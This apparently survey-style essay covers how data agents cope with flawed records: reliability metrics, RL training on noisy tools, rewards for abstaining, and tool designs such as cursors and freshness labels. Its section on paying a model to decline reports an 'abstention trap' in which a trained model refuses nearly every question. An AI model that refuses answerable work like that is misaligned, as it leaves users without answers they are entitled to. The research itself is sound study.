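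The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is that some difference will look significant by chance. Among 36 comparisons between equally good agents, about two would be expected to look significant, so the Era by Eon team corrected for the number of comparisons. *CatchBench* (2026), which tests methods for catching agents' failures, reports a 95% interval for every comparison, but each interval covers only that comparison.

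### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Imagine two agents that each pass half of their attempts. One always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while the other has a 50% chance on every task. Given five attempts at each task, they look very different:

| Agent | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks | 50% | 50% |
| 50% chance on every task | 97% | 3% |

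Researchers call these measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. They can estimate both from n runs of a task with s successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(s, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With two successes in five runs, pass@2 is 0.7 and pass^2 is 0.1.

An agent's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets and how many must succeed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but succeeded in all ten on only about 36%. On the Data Agent Benchmark, the best agent's score rises from 57% for one attempt to 70% for at least one success in five attempts.

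A high pass@k is useful if someone can recognize the successful attempt, for instance because a program passes its tests. When failures are silent, a manager with five different revenue figures can't easily tell which is right. For a report the agent must produce every month, pass^k is more relevant.

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its consistency is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when every run ends the same way and 0 when half of them succeed. They ran 15 models five times per task and found that overall reliability, which includes consistency, had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

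Consistency doesn't make an answer right. In SynthCorp, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same outdated count of Bronze members in all 12 runs.

### Planted faults and real ones

The scores depend on how often researchers choose to plant each fault. In RADAR, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro both average about 62% with code if all five kinds of damage count equally. If 60% of the damage were missing values and the other kinds made up 10% each, Gemini would lead by 68% to 56%. If outliers made up the 60% instead, o4-mini would lead by 73% to 63%. A company that knew how often each fault occurred in its own data could reweight the scores to match, but few are likely to have such counts.

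Published tests seldom base their fault rates on real data. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, injected errors such as failed tool calls at a fixed 20% probability. Most models handled these errors well, but the team warns that its tests of changed conditions cover only some of what agents encounter in practice.

There is a little more evidence on what kinds of faults real data has. *DCA-Bench* (2024) collected problems that users and maintainers had reported on eight platforms for sharing datasets. Of 197 problems with the data itself, 71 had the label "wrong value", 59 "hidden corruption" and only 15 "missing value". Missing values may be more common than these counts suggest, because people report only what they notice and may consider blanks normal. The files were also public, so the counts don't measure how often a company's agent reads an outdated copy or gets a truncated response.

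The Data Agent Benchmark's faults are more realistic in form because they come from interviews with companies, but the interviews didn't establish how often each one occurs. To find out whether failures on planted faults predict failures in real use, researchers would need to test the same agents on planted faults and on a company's own questions, with analysts checking the answers. None of the benchmarks described here has a published comparison of this kind.

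## Training agents on imperfect data

A test that can grade an agent can also train it, because training can reinforce the attempts that score well. An agent that practices on messy records might therefore learn to handle them. Mehta and colleagues trained a model on CoreCraft, their simulated shop whose order search returns at most ten orders and doesn't indicate when there are more. The model improved a lot, but it is much less clear whether the messy records contributed.

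### Sixteen attempts at each task

Mehta and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and a program makes its more successful behavior more likely. They started with GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, and split the tasks at random into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing. The training runs in a loop:

1. The model attempts a task 16 times. Each attempt has its own copy of the shop, so a refund in one doesn't change the records in another.
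2. A language model grades each final response against the task's rubric. The reward is the share of criteria that the response meets.
3. A method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of the whole group of 16.
4. The training program adjusts the model so that the text it wrote in above-average attempts, including its tool calls, becomes more likely. Text from below-average attempts becomes less likely.

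The comparison in step 3 gives each attempt a number called its advantage. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, give the standard formula:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Mehta and colleagues used a modified GRPO that also adapts the limit on how far one update can change the model.

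As an illustration, suppose a task asks for all of a product's orders in November, and one of its five criteria requires the full count. Three of the 16 attempts fetch the second page, which in CoreCraft means searching again over earlier dates. They meet every criterion and score 1.0, while the other 13 accept the first ten orders and score 0.8. The mean is 0.8375 and the standard deviation about 0.078, so the advantages are:

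- (1.0 − 0.8375) / 0.078 ≈ +2.08 for the three attempts that searched again
- (0.8 − 0.8375) / 0.078 ≈ −0.48 for the 13 that didn't

The update makes a second search more likely. But if none of the 16 attempts searches again, they all score 0.8 and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about pages from the task, even though every attempt made the mistake. If the model searches again in 5% of its attempts, 44% of groups (0.95¹⁶) contain no second search. At 1%, the figure is 85%.

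Groups with equal rewards are common. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Bench2Robust* that 38% of their training tasks produced no differences in reward until they added partial credit. CoreCraft's rubrics also give partial credit, but this only helps with skills that vary between attempts. If some attempts contain a better email but none contains a second search, the model learns to write better emails but not to search again.

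Models can be trained on recoveries they would not have found by themselves. *PALADIN* (2025) inserts tool failures into recorded agent runs, has GPT-5 write what the agent should have done next, and trains the model on the resulting runs.

GRPO also gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. An attempt that searches again but misses two other criteria scores only 0.6, so the update makes the second search less likely, along with the attempt's other steps. This should average out over many tasks, as long as attempts with complete counts usually score higher.

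### What GLM 4.6 learned

After one epoch, meaning one pass through the training tasks, GLM 4.6 passed 36.76% of the 150 test tasks, up from 25.37%. The gain is larger than the difference of about seven points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks. The model also improved on three benchmarks that were not part of its training:

| Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
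| CoreCraft, test tasks | 25.37 | 36.76 |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, several calls at once | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, single calls | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| tau2-bench, retail | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Toolathlon | 18.8 | 25.6 |

The Berkeley leaderboard tests whether a model writes correct tool calls. Toolathlon has 108 long tasks in 32 applications, such as grading assignments or keeping a product inventory synchronized across databases. Of the benchmarks, it is the least like a computer shop, so improvement on it is the best evidence that the model learned something general. The model also became more consistent, solving 19 of the Toolathlon tasks in all three runs, compared with 10 before training.

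Mehta and colleagues compared attempts from before and after training and found that the model got better at carrying out long procedures in the right order, applying constraints accurately and writing complete responses to customers. Their example of a constraint comes from a task to find orders with a certain status that a customer placed within 30 days after opening a support ticket. Before training, the model compared the dates inconsistently. Afterwards, it compared them explicitly, kept only orders placed after the ticket was opened, and enforced the 30-day limit.

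On Toolathlon, the average number of turns per task rose from 27.9 to 33.2. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the model made extra tool calls to check or refine its work.

### Whether the messy records helped

Mehta and colleagues don't report any improvement in fetching further results, so their paper doesn't show that the model learned to cope with the flaws in CoreCraft's data. They use the November search as an example of what leading models get wrong, and they expect rubric training to help with such mistakes, but they don't report how often GLM 4.6 made this one before and after training.

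The date example shows only that the model got better at filtering by date, not that it got better at deciding which of two contradictory timestamps to believe. The extra turns could include checks for missing records, but they could equally be retries or more steps of ordinary work.

The pass rate can rise without any large new skill. If every rubric had ten criteria and the model met each one independently, an increase from 87.2% to 90.5% per criterion would lift the pass rate from about 25% to 37%. Slightly better emails, formatting and arithmetic could produce the whole gain.

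The team did not test what the flaws contributed. They could have done so by training a second copy of GLM 4.6 in a version of CoreCraft with consistent timestamps, complete records and searches that report the total number of matches. For future work, they propose simpler versions with synthetic tasks, simpler rubrics or less complex records, but none with cleaner records.

The size of the gain is uncertain too. If the two CoreCraft scores came from independent samples of 150 tasks, the margin of error for their difference would be about 10 points, so the true gain could be from 1 to 22 points. The model faced the same tasks both times, which probably narrows the range, but Mehta and colleagues give no error range for this result. They trained one model for one epoch, and another model or a second run might give a different result. They also work for Surge AI, which builds such training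 environments and so benefits from the conclusion that realistic environments make better agents.

### The same model with and without noise

Other teams have made the comparison missing for CoreCraft by training models with and without "noise". The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this with a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan. The noise included ambiguous user instructions and tools that failed or returned inconsistent or partial results. Chen, Cai and colleagues did much the same with two smaller models, and their tool noise included truncated and misleading responses.

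These are the average success rates, in percent, on ordinary tests and on noisy versions of them. VitaBench covers food delivery, services in shops and travel:

| Model and test | No noise in training: ordinary / noisy test | Noise in training: ordinary / noisy test |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat, VitaBench | 28.6 / 13.3 | 29.3 / 20.5 |
| LongCat, tau2-bench | 87.1 / 62.2 | 88.2 / 67.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, VitaBench delivery | 21.3 / 16.0 | 22.3 / 21.5 |
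| Qwen3-8B, tau2-bench retail | 46.5 / 31.8 | 47.6 / 36.4 |

Training with noise raised the noisy scores by about 5 to 7 points and did not lower the ordinary ones. This is stronger evidence for practice with imperfect tools than the CoreCraft result, because the comparison models also went through reinforcement learning. But the results mix vague users with faulty tools, so it is unclear how much of the gain, if any, comes from handling bad data better. The study is also not independent of AgentNoiseBench, which supplied its noisy tests. Several members of Chen, Cai and colleagues' team helped to create that benchmark, and several work at Meituan. The noise in the tests probably resembles the noise in training, so the training might help less when a real database fails in other ways.

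The amount of noise added during training matters. Chen, Cai and colleagues let the model attempt each task 64 times and added noise to at most half of the attempts. They started without noise and increased it whenever the gap between clean and noisy success rates fell below five points. When they added noise to every attempt instead, Qwen3-8B scored 13.3% on the noisy delivery test, less than the 16.0% it scored after training without noise.

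They also calculated advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts. Suppose a task has eight clean attempts, six of which succeed, and eight noisy attempts, two of which succeed. If all sixteen were in one group, every success would have an advantage of +1.00. In separate groups, a noisy success has an advantage of +1.73 and a clean one +0.58, so the model learns more from attempts that succeed despite noise.

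Too many faults can leave a model with few successes to learn from. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to plan trips using tools that randomly returned unavailability errors. Error rates of up to 5% did little harm. At 10%, the model learned more slowly and did clearly worse on a test with working tools. The successful example runs used to prepare the model averaged about nine tool calls, and at that length a 10% error rate causes at least one error in about 61% of attempts (1 − 0.9⁹). Wu and colleagues tested the model only with working tools, so we can't tell from their experiment whether training with errors made it more robust.

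### Results for separate kinds of fault

The faults in *Bench2Robust*, from a team at Amazon, most closely resemble those of a company database. The agents serve retail customers, and 40% of tool calls are faulty until a task has had five faults. Six of the nine kinds of fault produce error messages. The other three produce none: the tool empties important fields, sets a status back to an earlier value (such as "delivered" to "pending"), or changes numbers by 10% to 25%.

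Chen, Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 937 tasks and tested it on 402 others. They also added notes to its instructions, with substitute tools, estimates of how often agents recover from each error, and rules such as retrying at least once. The notes also helped during training, because without them the model rarely recovered from a fault and so had few good attempts to learn from.

With faulty tools, the untrained model passed 20.1% of the test tasks. Training alone raised this to 26.4%, the notes alone to 36.9%, and both together to 40.8%. With working tools, the model passed about 64% before and after training. This table shows the pass rates for some of the faults:

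| Fault | Neither | Notes | Notes and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 12.4 | 32.5 | 38.1 |
| Emptied fields | 20.6 | 29.1 | 33.6 |
| Outdated status | 28.9 | 31.6 | 37.0 |
| Wrong number | 33.8 | 29.2 | 39.8 |

The notes helped most when there was an error message, probably because the agent then knew that their advice applied. They hardly helped when a status was outdated and may have made results worse when numbers were wrong. Training added 4.5 to 10.5 points on the three silent faults, which suggests that an agent can learn habits that protect it even without any sign of a problem.

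These figures need some caution because the model trained on all nine faults together and one task can have up to five, so a task in the "outdated status" row may well have failed because of a timeout. Each model also had only one training run. Ordinary GRPO without the notes didn't improve the score with faulty tools (23.0%, compared with 23.2% before), but the paper doesn't state whether that training included faults.

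The program also updated the notes' recovery estimates after each test task, according to whether the agent had really succeeded. This gave the notes an advantage that a company would struggle to reproduce, because nobody has that information when failures are silent. On a larger set of tasks that included the training ones, notes with fixed estimates still raised the untrained model's pass rate from 23.2% to 37.8%, compared with 41.6% when the estimates were updated.

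An agent can get better at handling a fault it never encountered in training. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples with typos in the requests, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions, but no tool failures. The model recovered about 27% of the accuracy that a model trained on clean examples lost to timeouts and similar errors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model had become more persistent. So even if GLM 4.6 did learn to run second searches, the unannounced limit in CoreCraft was not necessarily the cause.

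The type of training may also matter. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example runs. When a tool's response redirected the agent to another tool or value, the models trained with reinforcement learning scored above 0.86 on a measure of how actively they explored, while the fine-tuned models scored close to zero.

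None of these experiments isolates the effect of training on a particular database fault. Doing so would require training two otherwise identical agents, only one of them with outdated copies, contradictory records or cut-off results, and then testing both on that same fault. The experiments also don't train agents on data that arrive late, because they represent a timeout only as an error message.

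### Paying a model to decline

When the answer is not in the data, persistence doesn't help and the agent should decline to answer. *Bench2Robust* included impossible tasks in training but gave no reward for correctly stopping, because Chen, Nguyen and colleagues feared that such a reward would teach the agent to give up too early. Experiments with question answering show that this fear is justified.

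When only right answers earn a reward, a model gains nothing by refusing, and *TruthRL* (2025) reports that training with such a reward quickly drove refusals almost to zero. One remedy is to score wrong answers below refusals, for example −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a refusal. If the model's two sampled responses to a question are a refusal and a wrong answer, training then favors the refusal.

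But GRPO can turn a small incentive into a large one, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes the size of the difference between them. Suppose a model gives 15 wrong answers to a hard question and declines once. The refusal has an advantage of +3.87 whether its reward is 1 point higher than that of the wrong answers or only 0.05. *KARL* (2026) found that groups containing only wrong answers and refusals dominate what a model learns about abstention early in training. These groups can push the model into an "abstention trap", in which it declines so often that it stops getting better at answering.

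In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. When they gave it a reward of just 0.05 for refusing, it ended up refusing 99.9% of the questions.

The team got better results by first fine-tuning the model on 5,000 example searches, so that it could already answer about half of the questions. They then tied the reward for refusing to the difficulty of each question:

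reward for refusing = 1 − p^γ

Here p is the share of attempts that an earlier version of the model got right, and γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, refusing earns about 0.13 on a question the model gets right half the time and 0.45 on one it gets right 5% of the time. The program also lowers the reward when the model refuses more often than expected and raises it when the model refuses too seldom. These are the results, in percent of questions:

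| Reward for refusing | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 27.3 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 13.3 |
| Adjusted to the question (γ = 0.2) | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 |

The adjusted reward cut wrong answers by more than a third compared with no reward for refusing, and lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points. The model got 66.2% of the questions it chose to answer right, up from 55.9%. A fixed reward of 0.2 prevented about as many wrong answers but lost more right ones.

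If a wrong answer subtracts four times as much as a right answer adds, the model trained with the fixed reward of 0.8 scores highest of the four. But it would still score below zero, so a company for which wrong answers do that much harm would do better with an agent that refused every question.

Adding unanswerable questions to the training set had erratic effects. When they made up 30% of the questions, the model without the example searches refused 52.2% of the time in testing, while the model with them refused only 1.8% of the time. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers across several models without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

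It is uncertain how well this would carry over to databases. When a Wikipedia search fails, the agent usually has no relevant passage, which is a sign that it should decline to answer, but an outdated table may give no such sign. Training can only teach the agent to look for signs that exist, such as the date the data was last copied or a number of results exactly equal to the search limit.

These rewards also only distinguish between right, wrong and declined answers. A manager may prefer a partial answer with a caveat, such as "at least 1,000 dollars, but two orders have no amount." A rubric like CoreCraft's could reward this, with one criterion for the figure and another for the caveat. It would also need to penalize unnecessary caveats. None of the studies described here trained an agent that way.

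## Changing the tools instead of the agent

A company that can't retrain its agent can often change the tools the agent uses. Zhang argues that many repairs belong in the tools, because the data system has information the model can't work out, such as which copy a query read and whether a limit cut off some rows. A redesign can remove some defects, such as a response that never includes a total, but in Zhang's view a system can only expose or contain others, such as vague questions and dirty data. Zhang offers no experiment to support this argument.

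One objection is that agents will always encounter systems nobody has repaired. A company can't rewrite its suppliers' services, and Li, Guo and colleagues found silent failures in many such services. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't solve the problem either. Developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), but the protocol's July 2026 revision still has no pagination for the results of tool calls. A page of orders therefore comes with a cursor only if the developer added one.

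A company that doesn't control a tool can sometimes put a small program, called a wrapper, between the tool and the agent. If an order search accepts dates, the wrapper can search November in shorter periods and give the agent all 14 orders. If the search has no date filter or other way to divide the records, the wrapper can't get all the orders either.

### Totals, flags and cursors

In the shop example, the tool found 14 orders and returned ten without a notice. Its response had this form:

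```
{ "orders": [ ...10 orders... ] }
```

A better response to the same query would be:

```
{
  "orders": [ ...10 orders... ],
  "returned": 10,
  "total_matches": 14,
  "all_returned": false,
  "next_cursor": "p2",
  "next_step": "Repeat this search with cursor p2 to get the other 4 orders."
}
```

A developer can make these fields mandatory. In the Model Context Protocol, a tool may publish a schema for its output, and the server's structured results must then conform to it. If the schema requires "total_matches" and "all_returned", software can reject any response that omits them, though it can't check that the total is right.

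The explicit flag is useful even when there is a cursor. Under the Model Context Protocol, programs should treat a missing cursor as the end of the results when they list a server's tools and resources. But in a search tool's response, a missing cursor might only mean that the developer never added cursors.

Counting every match can be slow, because the database may have to scan far past the first page. A faster option is to request eleven rows and return ten. If an eleventh row exists, the tool can set "all_returned" to false without knowing the total.

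The total also lets an agent put an upper limit on a count made from one page. Suppose an agent has received 100 of the 343 accounts in Zhang's example, and 12 of those 100 meet some further condition. Any of the other 243 might meet it too, so the true count is between 12 and 255. Without the total, the agent can only conclude that the count is at least 12.

The evidence that agents act on such information is indirect. Kumar and Pandey's coding agents usually narrowed their search after a truncation notice, and Kaynar and colleagues' agents did better with an "unavailable" message than with partial data. But Dip and colleagues found that a warning alone helped most models little, and no agent in Petrova and colleagues' logs used a cursor to request a second page.

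Zhang therefore wants the system to enforce these conditions as well as report them. Before an answer reaches the user, a program would compare each claim with the results it is based on. If the shop's agent drafted a November total while "all_returned" was false, the program would reject the draft and the agent would have to get the other four orders. Plan-Run-Verify-Resolve already lets a program's format check override the model's assessment, and a completeness check could work the same way. The agent would answer fewer questions, though, because the program would block claims it couldn't check.

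Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends that developers who shorten long tool responses include instructions for the agent, such as to make several narrow searches instead of one broad one. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, limits tool responses to 25,000 tokens by default. Anthropic reports that redesigning its tools improved results on internal tests with Slack and Asana, but gives no separate figure for the effect of including instructions.

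Narrow searches work well for finding one message but less well for adding up a month's revenue. Anthropic also recommends tools that carry out several steps internally. For the shop, a revenue tool of this kind could return a sum of 1,200 dollars before refunds, with a note that 14 orders matched and two had no amount. A row limit would not affect the sum, and the agent would still know about the missing amounts.

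### Saving long outputs

A tool can also save its full output to a file and give the agent only part of it. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (Bai, Wang and Zhang, 2026) does this for agents that search networks of linked records, such as papers and their authors. When a command's output is too long, the model gets the beginning, the end, and a notice with the full size and the file's location. It can then search the file or write a program to process it. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also describes an agent program, built for the Toolathlon benchmark, with special handling for overlong responses. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) lists shortened outputs among the safeguards in the coding agent OpenDev.

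Saving the output helps only if the tool retrieved all the records. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a tool returned 20 of the 66 researchers at a university, and the agent never found the right paper. Saving that output would not have helped, because the other 46 researchers were missing from it.

Bai and colleagues' own solution is to give the agent the complete data as files. They compared this with fixed search tools on 710 queries, using the same model and agent program:

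| What the agent could use | First answer right (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed tools | 72.8 |
| Fixed tools and its own Python code | 74.2 |
| Complete files and search commands | 68.3 |
| Complete files and its own Python code | 75.2 |

Complete files helped only when the agent could write Python code to process them. Even then, the lead over fixed tools was only 2.4 points, and it nearly disappeared when the team used a different agent program with the files (73.0%). The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of saving long outputs, because it varied access to the underlying data instead.

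A saved output is a copy, so it can become stale. Model Context Protocol lets a tool return a link that the agent's program can open later, which would suit a saved result. The protocol also recommends, but does not require, that developers state how long identifiers issued for later tool calls last and return a clear error once they expire. Developers could do the same for saved results.

### Dates and sources

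A label such as "includes all changes up to 2 a.m. today" would have shown the shop's agent that its data couldn't include this morning's refunds. The label should give the time up to which the data are complete, because the time a program wrote a row can be misleading, as in the earlier salary example.

The Model Context Protocol lets a tool attach a "last modified" time to each item in its response but doesn't require one. In the protocol's examples, a list of tools has a lifetime of five minutes, while the results of tool calls have no lifetime.

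A label can also state which system is authoritative for a value. The shop's agent found two dates for the same order and chose the wrong one. If the response had explained that the order date determines the month of sale and the billing date only shows when the invoice was sent, the agent would have had a reason to keep the order in November.

Putting a date on data doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. Most of the agents in Mazumder and Lia's test ignored the year on an old population figure. It may be more reliable to have a program replace old facts with new ones by a fixed rule. Zhang cites a preprint in which systems that retrieve stored facts gave outdated values 15% to 40% of the time when they had to answer. With such a program, this fell to about zero. However, the result comes from a single preprint, and a company would first need to know which of its records replace which.

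Having a model read the code behind each table, as OpenAI does, may spare employees from labeling every dataset by hand. OpenAI's agent correctly explained the dip in connector usage, which shows that extra context can help. But this is one success, reported by the company that built the agent, so it doesn't show how often such context helps.

Answers that an agent saves for later need labels too. Zhang proposes marking each one as fresh, possibly stale or undecidable, based on a record of the data it used. Checking only the rows behind the old answer can miss changes. For example, if someone adds an account that was missing from the original count, the count becomes wrong even though none of the counted rows has changed. A cautious system would mark the answer as possibly stale, at the risk of some unnecessary updates.

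### Written definitions

A semantic layer is an agreed description of what a company's data mean, such as which table to use for online sales and how to calculate profit margin. It can be a document that the model reads, or software that turns requests for defined measures into SQL.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested the document form with 100 questions about a sample retail database of 25 tables. Three models each wrote one SQL query per question, first with only the table definitions and then with a document of about 9,000 characters as well. They couldn't inspect the data or try again. The team excluded one question because its reference query needed too much memory. These are the results for the other 99:

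| Model | Right without document (%) | Right with document (%) | Newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5 | 67.7 | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5 | 68.7 | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 | 68.7 | 27 | 4 |

Chance can't plausibly explain the gains of 17 to 23 points, but it could explain the differences between models. The document gave the models information missing from the table definitions, such as the fact that the inventory table has a separate stock count for each day. Without the document, models often added up the days and reported roughly 1,000 times the real stock. They also interpreted "last quarter" relative to today's date and found nothing, because the data end in 2009.

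Rumiantsau and Fokeev work at Cube, which sells semantic layers. They concede that although the analyst who wrote the document hadn't seen the final questions, someone who had seen no version of the questions might have written a less useful document. Some of the evidence they cite comes from outside companies that sell semantic layers. In a study with Bayer's drug-safety data, a document of business rules raised GPT-4's score on 60 questions from 8.3% to 78.3%.

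It is less clear how much the document would help a data agent, which can explore the data over several steps. Rumiantsau and Fokeev mention an internal experiment in which an agent that could access equivalent knowledge through tools did no better than the models with only the table definitions. But the agents in SynthCorp did much better when they could search the company's documents. The results may differ because SynthCorp's documents were unusually explicit and easy to connect to the tables.

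A semantic layer built as software can enforce definitions as well as describe them. If a model requests a measure that doesn't exist, it gets an error instead of a plausible number. Rumiantsau and Fokeev didn't test this, but they cite a benchmark by dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. In that benchmark, models that failed with a semantic layer typically refused to answer, while those that failed without one confidently gave wrong numbers.

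### Keeping the query

An agent's answer is easier to check if the system keeps the query that produced it. Dutta and Moharir propose that the model first write an "execution contract", which lists the tables, joins, filters and formula it will use. A program can then check that the tables exist, that the query contains every filter in the contract and that the answer matches the query's result. If the shop's contract specified the order date but the query used the billing date, the program would find the error.

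The test used the 100 public questions described earlier. The model got 24 right with contracts and 20 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of these right answers, 11 of the 24 with contracts and 11 of the 20 without failed the checks on the computation. The 95% intervals for these failure rates overlap widely (about 26% to 67% with contracts and 32% to 77% without), so the experiment doesn't show that contracts improve the model's work, and their main use would be to expose errors.

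A company would find fewer of those errors than the researchers did, because part of the researchers' check compares each query with a reference query, and a new question doesn't have one. The checker also rejects some valid queries that it can't match to the reference.

A plain-language summary is a poor substitute for the query itself. When Dutta and Moharir had the model summarize its plan before writing SQL, 83 of the 100 queries ran, but the answer was consistent with both the summary and the query in only 67 cases.

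Even a correct query can read an outdated copy of the data. For someone to repeat the calculation later, the system must also record which version of the data the query used and keep that version. Otherwise, if the result differs, it may be unclear whether the first answer was wrong or the data have changed.

### What better tools can't fix

A flag that all the records have arrived shows only that the tool returned every matching record in the source. If a clerk never entered one of the shop's 14 orders, the tool will correctly report that it returned all 13 matches. If the clerk entered 100 dollars for a 90-dollar order, the amount will be wrong even if the response is complete, current and from the right system. Finding such errors requires evidence from outside the database, such as a bank statement or a stock count.

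The labels can also be wrong. Suppose the nightly copy runs on time but the system that supplies it has stopped sending refunds. The copy gets today's date, and an agent that relies on the label trusts the old data more than it would without one. Likewise, a wrong definition in a semantic layer can affect every answer that uses it.

No tool can determine from the data alone what the user meant. Zhang suggests that an agent run the plausible interpretations of a question and ask the user only if the answers differ materially. The shop's net revenue for November is 1,400 dollars as of last night and 1,300 after this morning's refund. If the manager is closing last month's books, they could need either figure, depending on the shop's accounting rules.
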